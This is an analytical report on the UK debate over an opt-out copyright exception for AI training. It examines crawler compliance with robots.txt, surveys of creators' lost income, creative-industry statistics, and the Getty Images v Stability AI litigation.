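The largest companies mostly respected robots.txt. Liu and colleagues set up their own websites and watched which crawlers complied. Those of OpenAI, Anthropic and several other large companies did, but Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, did not. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) reported similar results for these companies. When the file barred crawlers from an entire site, OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot complied fully. PerplexityBot, from the AI search company Perplexity, had a compliance rate of about 20%, and Bytespider's was about 3%. The two studies' results differed for Apple's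 crawler, which complied in the first and almost never did in the second.

Such tests can identify a crawler only if it gives its real name. The News Media Association told the government that some AI developers disguised their crawlers as reputable ones or as human readers, and switched internet addresses to get round blocks. If so, the tests would overstate compliance. Cloudflare and similar companies can block crawlers at the network level, which is stronger than a request in a text file. But Liu and colleagues found that the lists of blocked crawlers were incomplete and that the method could not stop Google or Meta from using a site for training.

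Owners who use robots.txt also miss some crawlers. A file that names individual crawlers needs updating whenever a company launches a new one. Lawenda found that, depending on the country, between 20% and 42% of sites that opted out by naming crawlers named only one company's crawlers. Between 47% and 82% did not block Common Crawl, whose collection many developers use for training. A site that blocks GPTBot but not Common Crawl may therefore still end up in a training dataset.

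### The effect on search results

Newton-Rex wrote that if publishers opted out of AI training, "they opt out of being findable on the internet". He reasoned that search engines were adding AI summaries and that the available opt-out signals did not separate search from training.

He overstated a real problem. OpenAI has one crawler for training and another for search, so an owner can block the first and allow the second. But as Liu and colleagues point out, the owner cannot verify that pages collected for search never reach a training dataset. Some companies don't separate their crawlers this way. The government accepted in its impact assessment that owners could not always block a crawler for one purpose and allow it for another, and that a site might lose sales if it dropped out of search results.

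Newer standards are meant to fix this by letting owners state which uses they allow, whatever the crawler is called. Cloudflare introduced one, Content Signals, in September 2025. It adds a line to robots.txt that gives separate preferences for search, use as input to an AI system, and training, as *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) explains. Shoptet's default uses this line to allow search and refuse training. Another addition, Really Simple Licensing, lets site owners state their terms, including any payment.

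The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a revised robots.txt with similar categories. When the government published its report in March 2026, the task force had not agreed how to treat AI systems that look up web pages to answer a user's question. News publishers care a great deal about this use because a reader who gets the answer from a chatbot may never visit their site. All these standards make it easier to express a preference, but they still rely on crawlers to follow it.

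### Models that have already trained on the work

Opting out does not remove a work from a model that has already been trained. Newton-Rex gave the example of GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022 and was still available in November 2024. A writer who opted out between those dates would have had no effect on it. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it for anyone to download. Newton-Rex added that no opt-out scheme had ever required developers to retrain their existing models without the opted-out works.

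Developers also train new models on synthetic data, meaning text, images or music that an earlier model produced. If the earlier model was trained on a songwriter's work, the new one may benefit from that work without copying her song. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) argues that by the second or third generation of models, nobody can trace the people whose work made the synthetic data possible.

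Supporters of the opt-out did not dispute that it would leave existing models unchanged. Keller (2025), who answered the consultation for Open Future, a European digital policy foundation, thought that developers should remove opted-out works from their datasets and stop training new models on them, but should not have to make existing models "unlearn" them, which he said was not technically feasible. He suggested that developers publish each model's training date so that creators would know which opt-outs had come too late.

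Neither an opt-out nor an opt-in would remove works from models already trained on them. But an author who licenses a book under an opt-in agrees to its permanent use before training, usually for a fee. A creator who learns of an opt-out scheme a month late has lost control of any work already used for training, without having agreed to its use.

### Open Future's defence

Keller defended option 3 more fully than most of its supporters. He argued mainly that nobody actively manages the rights in most works on the public internet. Copyright lasts for decades and covers almost anything original, so if every user had to get permission, ordinary data analysis would require tracing owners who cannot be found. This would affect journalists who analyse large sets of documents as well as AI companies. With an opt-out, owners who care can refuse, and everyone else's work remains available. He wanted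 the UK to follow the EU's version of the opt-out closely.

Keller claimed that rights holders who wished to exercise their rights would be no worse off than under a rule requiring permission. This is where he and the campaigners really disagreed, and his own response gives reasons to doubt him. He listed four faults in robots.txt, the only tool in wide use:

- Only the people who run a website can set it, and they are often not the rights holders.
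- It does little for music and film, which people mostly do not distribute over the open web.
- It cannot deal with media files embedded in a page.
- It cannot refuse AI training as such, only particular crawlers.

The third and fourth of these are technical problems that better standards might solve. The first is Newton-Rex's objection about other people's websites. Keller responded by proposing a public register and laws requiring AI developers to obey every standard form of opt-out. He was therefore defending a system that did not yet exist, as ministers were when they promised not to introduce the exception without workable tools.

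The EU has adopted an opt-out and some large publishers use it, but the tools to support it have not followed quickly. The foundation Open Future complained in *LAION Round 2*, its commentary on a German appeal court's ruling of December 2025, that the various opt-out tools still had no common vocabulary. A developer's software could therefore not reliably determine what a given refusal covered. A court in Amsterdam had already held that a robots.txt file naming only some AI crawlers was not a sufficient opt-out.

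Between December 2025 and January 2026, the European Commission consulted on which forms of opt-out developers should recognise. Open Future (2026) sent it an assessment of the existing and proposed mechanisms. By October 2026, according to Lawenda, the Commission had still not published a list.

British ministers similarly reported in March 2026 that current tools "do not support all right holders' needs" and that there were problems with adoption and compliance. They proposed to work with industry on best practice and to keep the need for regulation under review.

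## What income did creators say they would lose?

Creators wanted the right to refuse AI training partly so that they could charge for it. Campaigners' claim that option 3 would take money from creators covered three losses: licence fees that AI companies would no longer owe for training, income from clients and audiences who would choose AI output over human work, and bargaining power over any payments that remained.

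Most of the campaign's evidence about income concerned AI replacing human work. A copyright exception with an opt-out would probably have made little difference to that, because British customers could already use models trained abroad. It would, however, have directly ended some licence fees, and it might have weakened creators' bargaining position.

### Licence fees for training

Option 3 would have ended fees in the UK only for works that developers could lawfully access and whose owners had not opted out. Developers would still have needed licences for private archives and other material they could not lawfully access without a deal.

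At first, creators would have lost few actual payments. Large AI firms trained their main models abroad, so they owed few fees under existing British copyright law. According to the UK government's impact assessment, that law may affect smaller firms more, because those that build or adapt specialised models in the UK may find it harder to move the work abroad.

Creators had more to lose if the market changed. If American courts ruled against unlicensed training, or website owners got better at blocking crawlers, developers would have to buy material they had been taking for free. A British exception could then have held licensing back by making the UK one of the more permissive places to train. The government thought option 3 might increase licensing instead, but it called the overall effect uncertain and did not quantify it.

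### What AI companies have paid, and to whom

Licensing deals are the best evidence that training material has a price. The government cited research by CREATe, a University of Glasgow centre that studies the creative economy, which found about 14 major deals reported in 2024 in which the content supplier had a British parent company. Only four AI companies, all American, made these deals. Most of the sellers were large rights holders, and they mainly sold access to restricted or private material. It was often unclear whether freelances or small firms working for them received anything.

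HarperCollins's deal with Microsoft is one of the few where the payment to individuals is known. Authors reportedly received $2,500 per book, and hundreds accepted. That is a worthwhile sum for an old title that no longer sells. However, the government doubted that it would be practical for developers to pay authors individually at the scale on which they train large models.

Other payments went to companies that had not created the material. Reddit, a discussion site whose users write the posts, used to let crawlers copy its pages, then began requiring permission and made major deals with OpenAI and Google. Its experience suggests that a company can charge for public web pages if it can keep crawlers out and the buyer has no good substitute, though a poet with a personal website can seldom meet either condition.

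The largest payment came from a class action that authors and publishers brought against Anthropic over its use of books from pirate websites. The case ended in a settlement, which Morrison (2026), in *All 2.4 million of Britain’s creative workers are at risk*, reported as a £1.11 billion award by an American court. The judge had already ruled that training on books could be fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, so the sum is better evidence of the cost of piracy than of the price of a training licence.

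All these sums are small compared with the losses creators feared from AI competition. According to the impact assessment, the worldwide market for AI training datasets was worth £2.2 billion, about 1% of global investment in AI in 2024. If British creative businesses had received all of it, their sector's recorded output would have risen by about 1.5%. Prices might rise if courts or governments required licences more widely, though nobody knows by how much.

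In a BPI survey of its member record companies, published in *UK music industry on the cusp of AI licensing boom*, 77% of respondents saw licensing music for AI as key to future growth, but only 16% were actively exploring partnerships with AI developers. Almost all (97%) considered the existing copyright framework critical to enabling such licensing. For most of these companies, option 3 therefore mainly threatened income they hoped to earn, rather than existing income.

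### The *Brave New World?* report

Five creators' organisations collected their evidence in *Brave New World? Justice for Creators in the Age of GenAI*, which they launched in London on 29 January 2026, seven weeks before ministers dropped their preference for option 3. The five were the Independent Society of Musicians (ISM), the Society of Authors, Equity, the Association of Illustrators and the Association of Photographers. Together they reach more than 80,000 creators, according to the Association of Photographers' launch statement, *Brave New World?* (2026).

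The report compiles surveys that the five bodies conducted between 2023 and 2025, according to The Stage's *On the brink*. Some 10,000 people answered them. The Freelance's *Tell your MP now about the Brave New World of 'AI'* credits Rachael Drury, a researcher with a recent doctorate on computer-generated creativity, with much of the work. The report is a useful collection of what members told their own organisations, but it cannot provide a single rate of loss for British creators, because different professions answered different questions in years when the technology was changing quickly.

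The organisations used the findings to argue for a "CLEAR" framework: consent, licensing, ethical use of training data, accountability and remuneration. In the foreword, Beeban Kidron accused the government of "presiding over one of the greatest acts of theft in modern history".

The most alarming claim about jobs appeared in two versions. Graphic Competitions' *Justice For Creators In The Age Of Generative AI* reported that AI had already taken one in three creative jobs, and Morrison repeated this. The Independent's *Nearly three-quarters of musicians fear AI will threaten their careers* reported that one in three creative jobs were at risk. The first version cannot be true of the whole sector. A third of 2.4 million jobs is 800,000, and the organisations themselves said the sector still supported 2.4 million. Perhaps about a third of some group of respondents had lost some work, which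 would be serious but would not mean that their jobs had disappeared.

### How could 99% of creators know?

The report's best-known finding was that 99% of creators said AI companies had scraped their work without consent. The government repeated the figure in its impact assessment and attributed it to the ISM. In a summary of the report, the law firm Wiggin applied it to all 10,000 or so people surveyed. But these people had answered several different surveys, so they probably did not all answer the same question about scraping.

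Few creators could have known whether their work had been used, because developers rarely disclose which works they use. The five organisations had asked for simple tools for checking whether a dataset contained a creator's work. Morrison, who was sympathetic to the campaign, wrote more carefully that 99% "believe" this had happened. The Institute for the Future of Work also described the finding as a belief.

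Respondents to other surveys were much less certain. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which collects money for writers when others copy their work, received answers from 13,574 members. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* reported that 77% of them did not know whether AI companies had used their work. Among those who knew of such use, 7% had given permission. The government's impact assessment cites the ISM's figure but also a survey by an artists' collecting society, in which 22% said developers had used their work and 63% were unsure.

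Novelists were more confident. When the University of Cambridge surveyed 258 of them in 2025, 59% said they knew that developers had used their work without permission or payment. Some may have had good evidence. Some of the pirated book collections used in training had become public, so authors could search them for their own titles, but most musicians had nothing comparable to search.

The 99% may still have been right. AI companies collect billions of items, and developers have said they could not train today's leading models without copyright works. A musician whose recordings have been on the web for ten years has probably had something copied. But this conclusion comes from how the industry works, and the survey shows only that almost everyone who answered shared it.

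### Work that AI had already replaced

In the report, 86% of authors said AI had already reduced their earnings, 72% said it had cut their job opportunities, and 57% said their career was no longer sustainable, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework*. Among literary translators, 43% said AI had reduced their earnings and 36% reported cancelled or redirected commissions.

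The translators' figures appear to come from a survey that the Society of Authors ran in January 2024. The European Writers' Council, to which the society belongs, reports that the survey of the society's 12,500 members and other authors received 787 responses, so at most about 6% of the members replied. Barone, in *Society of Authors*, reported at the time that a third of translators were losing work to AI. Translators were among the first affected, probably because a client can get a usable draft from a machine and pay a person only to correct it.

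Surveys of musicians and performers reached different groups and produced different results. A notice in The Unsigned Guide, a directory for musicians, invited all musicians, composers and industry members to complete the ISM's two-minute survey on AI and copyright. Complete Music Update's *UK government needs to urgently address creator concerns over AI* (2026) reported the ISM's results alongside those of PRS for Music, which had surveyed its own members. CREATe studied screen performers for the British Equity Collecting Society, which pays them royalties, and described its method in *Behind the Scenes* (2024). Moises, which sells AI music software, and Water & Music surveyed musicians who already used AI.

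| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISM, 2025 | Musicians and others in the industry who chose to take part | Whether unregulated generative AI threatened their ability to earn a living | 73% said it did |
| PRS for Music, September 2025 | More than 2,600 songwriters, composers and other members | Whether AI could harm their livelihoods | 76% said it could, up 7 points since 2023 |
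| University of Cambridge, 2025 | 258 published novelists | Whether generative AI had already reduced their income, and whether it would | 39% said it had; 85% expected it to |
| CREATe, 2024 | 2,469 members of the performers' collecting society | Digital imitations of their face or voice | 19% had received a request for images or recordings to make one; 8% said someone had made one without consent |
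| Moises and Water &amp; Music | Musicians who used AI and earned money from their work | Whether AI had changed their income | 26% reported a rise, under 4% a fall and 56% no change |

The ISM and PRS for Music asked about a threat, so their results do not show how many musicians had lost money. MusicRadar's *It is clear why creators are concerned* reported that more than 70% of PRS members said they understood how AI music creation worked, 19% more than in 2023, so ignorance of the technology does not obviously explain their worry. Wiggin's summary does mention musicians who said their income had fallen by up to 50% as AI replaced paid work, but that figure is the top of a range and does not show the typical loss.

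The 86% figure for writers in *Brave New World?* is more than double the 39% of novelists who told the Cambridge researchers that AI had already reduced their income. The surveys covered different groups. The Society of Authors also represents translators, illustrators and non-fiction writers, who depend more on commissions, and many novelists who reported a loss were thinking of the other writing jobs that support their fiction. People who have lost work to AI also have more reason to answer a survey about it. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* is perhaps the better guide to novelists, though its sample of 258 is small and the income losses are self-reported.

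The Moises survey shows how much results can depend on who is sampled. Neither its respondents nor the ISM's represent British musicians as a whole. The Moises survey covered AI users, so it was unlikely to include musicians who had lost work to AI and disliked it, while musicians who were making money with AI had little reason to answer the ISM's call.

Creators also can't easily tell how much of a fall in their income AI has caused. Researchers at the University of Glasgow found that authors' earnings had been falling for two decades, and that the decline had sped up by 2022, before most people had heard of generative AI. *Future of UK's writing profession is under threat* reports that advances had become rarer and that almost half of authors had never received one. The project's investigator, Amy Thomas, thought the pandemic, Brexit and the cost of living had made the decline worse. Performers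 also had low earnings for reasons unconnected with AI. In *Audiovisual performers under threat from AI and low earnings, finds UofG survey*, the university contrasted their pay with the surging profits of streaming platforms. Many people in these professions were already struggling when AI arrived, so a modest loss of work could do great damage, but AI is not to blame for the whole decline.

### Forecasts of lost music revenue

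The collecting societies Sacem, in France, and GEMA, in Germany, also commissioned a forecast from the consultancy Goldmedia. According to GEMA, Goldmedia combined market analysis and expert interviews with a survey of more than 15,000 of their members. *AI and Music* projected the damage to music creators' revenue up to 2028. Goldmedia expected the market for music AI to exceed $3 billion within a few years, equivalent to 28% of what collecting societies worldwide collected for music in 2022.

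In November 2024 CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, published a five-year forecast for music and audiovisual work worldwide. *A.I. is moving at light speed* (Harris, 2025) recommended it to fellow musicians in New York. The music press reported such forecasts as a loss of about a fifth of musicians' income, as in Ultimate Classic Rock's *Musicians May Lose Fifth of Income to AI*. In that article Björn Ulvaeus, CISAC's president, urged Australia and New Zealand to set "a gold standard in AI policy".

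A forecaster has to assume how much AI music will replace human music and how much will be additional, such as a soundtrack for a home video that would otherwise have had none. That split cannot be worked out from the size of the AI market. The societies that paid for these studies also had an interest in a high estimate, because they were asking governments for protection.

A more basic limitation for the British argument is that the forecasts do not isolate the effect of an opt-out exception like option 3. France and Germany already had such an exception when Goldmedia projected losses there, but CISAC also expected losses worldwide, under many different copyright laws. A forecaster would have to compare musicians' incomes with and without an opt-out to measure its effect.

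### Would option 3 have replaced more human work?

The surveys also don't show what losses a new exception would add. British creators were describing work they had lost under the existing law, which generally required a licence for commercial training in the UK. Their losses are evidence that AI was harming some of them and that the existing law had not prevented it.

The government accepted in the impact assessment that freelancers might lose work as AI replaced creative services. It considered the effect of British copyright law on these losses "highly uncertain", and thought the effect could be especially small under options 2 and 3, because neither would have restricted models trained abroad. An advertising agency in Manchester could use an American image or music generator whether or not Parliament created an exception.

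Option 1 might have made more difference, since it would have required anyone offering a model in Britain to have licensed its training material. But a composer may be paid for the training and still lose commissions to the licensed model. Higher licence costs could discourage some use of AI by raising its price, but developers currently spend far more on staff, hardware and energy than on data.

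Campaigners also had a strong fairness argument for connecting the two. Paul W Fleming, Equity's general secretary, told The Stage it was "particularly galling" that AI output competed with the people whose work or likeness had gone into it. A translator who loses her job to a machine trained on her own translations has a grievance that a typist replaced by a word processor did not have, even if she would have lost the job with or without an opt-out rule.

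Morrison doubted that Britain could make American technology companies comply with the CLEAR framework. He preferred a higher digital services tax, or a new tax on phones, laptops and tablets, with the proceeds going to the creative industries. Such a tax would raise money regardless of where companies trained their models, but it would not give creators control over their work, and the government would decide who received the money.

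### Bargaining power

An opt-out system could have reduced the value of a work even if its creator had successfully opted out. Suppose an AI company wants ten thousand pieces of calm piano music. If most pianists have not opted out, the company can train on their recordings for free and has little reason to pay a pianist who has. The government recognised this risk in its impact assessment, and thought generic images and unstructured text might be worth little if developers could find free alternatives. Kate Bush would be in a better position, because a company that wants her recordings cannot get them from anyone else.

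Option 3 might really have caused this, and the loss would have fallen hardest on creators whose work was useful in bulk but easy to replace. Existing law gave them a better claim in principle, because a developer training a model in Britain would have needed permission from every pianist.

But much of the imbalance already existed. A few large AI companies do most of the buying, mainly from large publishers and labels. Computer Weekly's *UK copyright law unfit for protecting creative workers from AI* argued that copyright markets favour giant corporations over individual creators, so it was unclear how much any of the four options would help individuals. Wolters Kluwer's *Report on a roundtable on music, generative AI, and copyright* recorded participants at a University College London discussion saying that successful efforts to secure payment and credit were almost all about major labels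 and featured artists. Session musicians, who play on other people's recordings, often got no share.

In *Brave New World?*, five organisations shared this concern. According to Wiggin, they wanted different licensing arrangements for each profession, negotiated with its unions, and suggested that legislation might have to set minimum standards. They feared secret deals in which powerful intermediaries kept most of the revenue. Performers could also apply pressure without relying on copyright. At the end of 2025, Equity's members in film and television said almost unanimously that they were prepared to take industrial action for better protection from AI.

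In the ALCS survey, 81% of writers said they would welcome collective licensing for AI. Many were willing to let companies train on their work if they had given permission (91%) and received fair compensation (96%) and appropriate credit (87%). ALCS had an interest in this result because it would be an obvious candidate to run the scheme. In *A Brave New World*, which is separate from the five organisations' similarly titled report, ALCS argued that writers should participate fully because a high proportion of them own the rights to their work.

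Caroline Dinenage, still chair of the Commons culture committee, called the first licensing agreements encouraging in a September 2026 interview with ALCS, *If authors can't make a living, we will all be poorer*. She said collective licensing was the best way to make sure small rights holders were not "swallowed up". A collective licence would let thousands of pianists refuse together or name one price. But this would work only where the law required the AI company to have a licence. Under option 3, the scheme would first have had to get all the pianists to opt out.

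### How big are the creative industries?

Campaigners regularly compared the size of the creative industries with that of the AI sector. They said the creative industries provided 2.4 million jobs and contributed between £120 billion and £146 billion a year. These amounts are gross value added (GVA), which is roughly the value of what a sector produces minus what it buys from other businesses, so creators' earnings are only part of GVA.

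The amounts differ mainly because people were using statistics for different years.

| Who used the figure | Amount | Year it describes |
|---|---|---|
| PRS for Music, early 2026 | "over £120 billion" | Not specified |
| The Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, May 2026 | £124 billion, 5.2% of the economy | 2023 |
| *Brave New World?*, January 2026 | £124.6 billion | Not specified |
| BPI, 2025 | £125 billion | Not specified |
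| UK government, March 2026 | £146 billion, nearly 6% of the economy | 2024 |

The first figure is from PRS for Music's *More creators now worried about AI music competing with human created music*. The Bennett School's figure is from *Understanding growth in the creative industries* (2026), and the BPI's is from *New survey reveals UK fans want greater transparency over AI generated music*. *AI Adoption Plan* (Davies, 2026) also used the government's newer total in June. Morrison gave £125 billion as the figure for 2024, but the official figure was £146 billion, so he understated his own case.

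The larger problem is that £62 billion of the £146 billion, or 42%, comes from IT, software and computer services, a category that contains a significant part of the AI sector. Advertising and marketing contribute £24 billion, and film, television, radio and photography together contribute the same amount. Without the IT and software category, the total falls to about £84 billion. Software makers also have a stake in copyright law, but they are not who most of the campaign's audience would have pictured.

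*Brave New World?* compared the creative industries, which were worth £124.6 billion and provided 2.4 million jobs, with an AI sector worth £11.8 billion and employing 86,000 people. Digital Camera World's *Generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within five years* described the creative sector as almost 30 times larger. That is about right for jobs, but by value the ratio is closer to eleven. Both comparisons also count some AI firms in both sectors. Excluding software, the 2024 total for the creative industries is still about seven times the AI sector's value.

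Music makes up only a small part of the £125 billion or £146 billion attributed to the creative industries. Tom Kiehl of UK Music told the Lords committee in November 2025 that the music industry contributed £7.6 billion and employed more than 216,000 people, according to the UK Parliament transcript. It was therefore misleading to present the whole sum as what would be lost if musicians, writers and actors could no longer make a living.

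The creative industries' gross value added could grow while creators earned less. Between 2010 and 2024 it rose by 60%, compared with 24% for the whole economy, while authors' earnings fell. By December 2025, 43% of creative businesses used AI. The share was 39% in film, television, video and photography but only 12% in music, performing and visual arts. A production company that replaces a freelance composer with an AI service may become more profitable, and its gain would appear in official statistics as growth in the creative industries.

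## Why did photographers and illustrators object?

The government had illustrated option 3 with a photographer who opts out on a blog, but few working photographers keep their pictures in one place. A food photographer might supply one picture to a restaurant, a magazine and a stock library, which licenses pictures to anyone who pays. Each customer publishes the picture on a site the photographer does not run, and other people copy it from there.

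Songwriters faced a similar problem, but pictures are more exposed. A publisher can put one chapter of a novel online to sell the rest, but photographers who want commissions have to show whole pictures. When somebody copies an image, any caption crediting the photographer is left behind, and the metadata is often lost too. The UK government acknowledged in its impact assessment that no single standard or tool identifies works published online, their owners and the permissions a user needs.

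Some photographers have apparently taken pictures off their websites. The Association of Photographers (AOP), a professional body with an estimated 3,000 members, published a survey in January 2026 that recorded a 46% drop in the number of photographs publicly visible on members' websites. According to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026), the association thought the reason was "most likely concern over the illegal scraping of their work". Members may have had other reasons, such as moving their portfolios to social media. But if the association was right, photographers were protecting their pictures by hiding them from potential clients. A reliable opt-out would have let them keep the pictures public, but none existed.

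### Competition from image generators

Services such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion make pictures from written descriptions, quickly and often for free. In *AI and Artists*, Selhi (2024) reported that clients were already choosing AI output over human work in graphics, photography and illustration. She is head of policy at the Design and Artists Copyright Society (DACS), which collects royalties for visual artists.

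Stock photographs are especially easy to replace with AI-generated images, because someone who needs a picture of a business meeting for a brochure rarely cares who is in it or whether the meeting really happened. But a couple getting married still needs a photographer at the wedding.

Many artists had little income to spare. According to Selhi, more than 70% of visual artists were freelances with little or no social security. In a DACS-funded study, researchers at CREATe found that people whose main occupation was visual art had a median self-employed income of £12,500 a year, 64% less than the median British worker earned. Their self-employed income had fallen by 47.5% in real terms between 2010 and 2023. The popular image generators arrived only in 2022, so AI can explain very little of that fall.

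Illustrators also worried about imitation. In a DACS survey, 69% of respondents were concerned that AI-generated pictures would mimic their style, according to DJS Research's *Almost nine in ten artists want the UK government to bring in* (2024). Copyright does not protect style, so an illustrator can sue over a copy of her drawing but usually not over a new drawing in her style, whether a person or a machine made it. Her copyright is therefore most useful against AI at the training stage, when a developer copies the drawings themselves, and Option 3 would have weakened her rights at that stage.

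### How much work had they lost?

The AOP surveyed its members several times, and the results suggest that losses grew quickly. The Society of Authors also asked the illustrators it represents about AI.

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AOP, September 2024 | AOP members | 30% had lost commissioned work to generative AI |
| AOP, early 2025 | AOP members | 58% "affected" by generative AI; average loss of £14,400 |
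| AOP, published January 2026 | About 600 of an estimated 3,000 members | 58% had lost work; average loss of £35,000 a year |
| Society of Authors, probably January 2024 | Illustrators, who were some of the 787 respondents | 37% said AI had reduced their earnings; 26% reported cancelled or redirected commissions |

The September 2024 result and the £14,400 figure come from 1854 Photography's *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves*. The £35,000 figure comes from Digital Camera World, and the illustrators' results come from Publishers Weekly.

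The figures for early 2025 differ. 1854 Photography wrote that the 30% had increased "by 21 per cent" in five months, which would make it 51% if the magazine meant percentage points and 36% if it meant a relative increase. The Association of Photographers gave 58% for February 2025. The two 58% figures may not measure the same thing, because "affected" may cover more than lost work. If they do, the share of members losing work stopped rising during 2025 while the average loss more than doubled.

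1854 Photography also reported a total loss of about £43.2 million across the AOP's membership. That figure is £14,400 multiplied by 3,000, so it rests on the unlikely assumption that members who did not answer the survey lost as much as those who did.

Respondents to the latest survey also said their income had risen by 10% over the year, according to PetaPixel. This is compatible with the reported losses, because photographers can earn more than last year and still less than they would have without AI. But they have to estimate the difference, because a photographer who quotes for an advertising job and hears nothing back may never learn whether the client used AI, hired somebody cheaper or cancelled the campaign.

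Digital Camera World reported the AOP's warning that generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within five years. PetaPixel described a downward trend in commissions in the survey, which gives the warning some support, but the rise in income is evidence against it. The results are good evidence that many AOP members believed they had lost substantial work, but weaker evidence of how much money British photographers as a whole had lost.

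1854 Photography reported that 32% of illustrators had lost work. MLex's *Generative AI leading to new kind of industrial collapse* (2026), which summarised the *Brave New World?* report by the five creators' organisations, put the share at a third, probably the same result rounded up. Both figures are close to the AOP's for September 2024.

### What their organisations asked for

DACS had opposed a broad mining exception well before option 3. In December 2021 it brought artists together to help it answer an earlier government consultation. DACS's *AI & Artists* reports that most of them considered licensing vital because it gave them a say in how their work was used as well as payment. In response to a later white paper on AI regulation, DACS asked for an opt-in and warned that models may be unable to "unlearn" work they have already trained on.

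Selhi argued that British copyright law needed no further exceptions, because developers could and should license whatever they needed for training. She thought AI companies should respect opt-out tools where artists had used them, but should not treat them as a replacement for a licence. She also wanted artists to be able to find out whether a third party had wrongly authorised AI training on their behalf. This matters to illustrators and photographers because their clients and agencies often hold copies of their work.

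DACS's *New survey shows 89% of UK artists want the Government to better* proposed blanket licences and levies as ways to pay artists. Under a blanket licence, a user pays one fee for access to many artists' work. A levy is a charge set by law, often on equipment or services, and a collecting society distributes the money. Both would avoid the expense of negotiating a separate price for each picture.

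In the same survey, 84% of respondents said they would sign up for a licensing scheme, but 95% said developers should ask before training on their work. A levy would not meet the demand for consent if it paid artists for uses they could not refuse. DACS also had an interest in the outcome, because it already distributes royalties and would be an obvious choice to distribute any new payments.

During the consultation, DACS and the Association of Illustrators advised artists on how to respond. *Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence ends 25 February* (Making Mark, 2025), a post on a personal art blog, relayed their advice and described the proposal as a response to pressure to make AI training easier for mainly American technology companies.

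In October 2025, organisations representing more than 100,000 artists, illustrators and photographers issued a joint statement calling for an end to unauthorised scraping. Ware (2025) reported that the groups wanted AI companies to pay settlements for past use, disclose their training datasets and agree to fair licences. The AOP, which issued the statement with the Association of Illustrators, DACS and the collecting society PICSEL, complained that the companies "continue to remain silent".

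These demands went beyond defeating option 3. An exception for future training could have made it harder to charge for new uses, but keeping the existing law would not have made companies pay for work they had already used. The organisations needed either the companies' agreement or a successful lawsuit to get that payment.

### The survey behind the government's 22%

In a survey cited in the government's impact assessment, 22% of artists said developers had used their work and 63% were unsure. The assessment did not clearly identify the survey. The text attributed it to a collecting society for artists, but the footnote credited "DCMS AI and Artists' Work", and DCMS is the government's culture department.

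The publisher was almost certainly DACS, and "DCMS" was a mistake. DACS released a report called *Artificial Intelligence and Artists' Work* in January 2024, and CISAC's *New survey shows 89% of UK artists want the Government to better* names DACS as the publisher. DACS's own list of main findings does not include the 22% or the 63%, so only the title and the government's description of the publisher link the report to DACS.

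DACS ran the survey on SurveyMonkey at the end of 2023 and invited people through its mailing list and social media. It received 1,000 responses, 94.2% from artists and the rest from artists' representatives or beneficiaries. According to LBC's *Visual artists need better protection from AI, group warns* (2024), DACS sent the poll to all 180,000 of its artist members worldwide. If so, fewer than 1% responded. Of the artists who responded, 85% had practised for more than ten years.

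The figures were over two years old when ministers cited them as evidence that artists lacked information about AI training. They support that claim fairly well, but they cannot show how much art developers had copied, because few artists could check whether their work had been used.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images could afford far more easily than a freelance photographer to test in court whether copyright protected pictures from AI training. In 2023 it sued Stability AI in the High Court, alleging that the company had copied millions of its images, along with their text and metadata, to train Stable Diffusion. The captions were useful because an image generator learns from captioned images which words go with which pictures. As Hogan Lovells explain, Getty also alleged that Stable Diffusion's output reproduced its content, and sued over its database rights and trade marks.

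The trial took place in June 2025 (High Court, 2025). By closing submissions, Getty had dropped its training claim because it had no evidence that any training took place in the UK. It had also dropped its copyright claim over the output, and dropping these two claims ended its database claim.

The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, later dismissed the abandoned claims, but insisted on explaining in her order what had happened to them. According to the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she wanted to prevent any later suggestion, in the UK or elsewhere, that the court had decided them. The case therefore does not establish whether training on copyright pictures in Britain is lawful.

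Getty was left with a claim of secondary infringement. British law forbids importing or dealing commercially in an article, such as a pirated DVD, while knowing or having reason to believe that it is an infringing copy. Under the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, an imported article also counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that this covered Stable Diffusion, even if the model contained no pictures, because Stability would have had to copy Getty's pictures in Britain to build it there.

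On 4 November 2025 the judge accepted part of this argument. She held that an AI model could in principle be an "article", even though it is not a physical object. But she decided that Stable Diffusion, which had learned from Getty's pictures, was not an infringing copy because, as CMS summarise the ruling, it did not store any copies of them.

Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim because earlier versions of Stable Diffusion had sometimes generated pictures bearing its watermarks, which picture agencies print across unpaid previews. CMS call these cases "isolated" and "historic", and by December 2025 Stability had retired all the models concerned. This part of the judgment protects a picture agency's brand but gives photographers no right to stop AI training.

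On 16 December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement and refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks. She said Getty's appeal had "a real prospect of success" and depended on a pure question of law that no court had considered before. According to CMS's summary, Stability received permission to appeal on secondary infringement, but the court's record shows it was Getty.

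Getty was due to put its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, and Hogan Lovells list the appeal as pending. Getty cannot use the appeal to revive the training claim it abandoned. It is pursuing that complaint in the United States, where it withdrew its original case in Delaware and filed a new one in California, according to Mills & Reeve.

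### Applying British law to training abroad

The High Court's ruling weakened the campaigners' claim that British copyright law was already a "gold standard" that needed only enforcement. The News Media Association's Owen Meredith had likened models trained abroad to imported goods made from parts stolen in Britain. Under the court's interpretation, however, the import rule would cover a model only if it contained infringing copies, not if it had merely been trained on them.

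But the same result strengthened the campaigners' case for going further than option 0. They wanted British copyright law to apply to models trained abroad, and the Getty ruling shows why existing law might not achieve that. If Getty wins its appeal, the law could move closer to this position without new legislation. Even then, companies might argue that they import nothing when a model stays on a foreign server and British customers use it over the internet.

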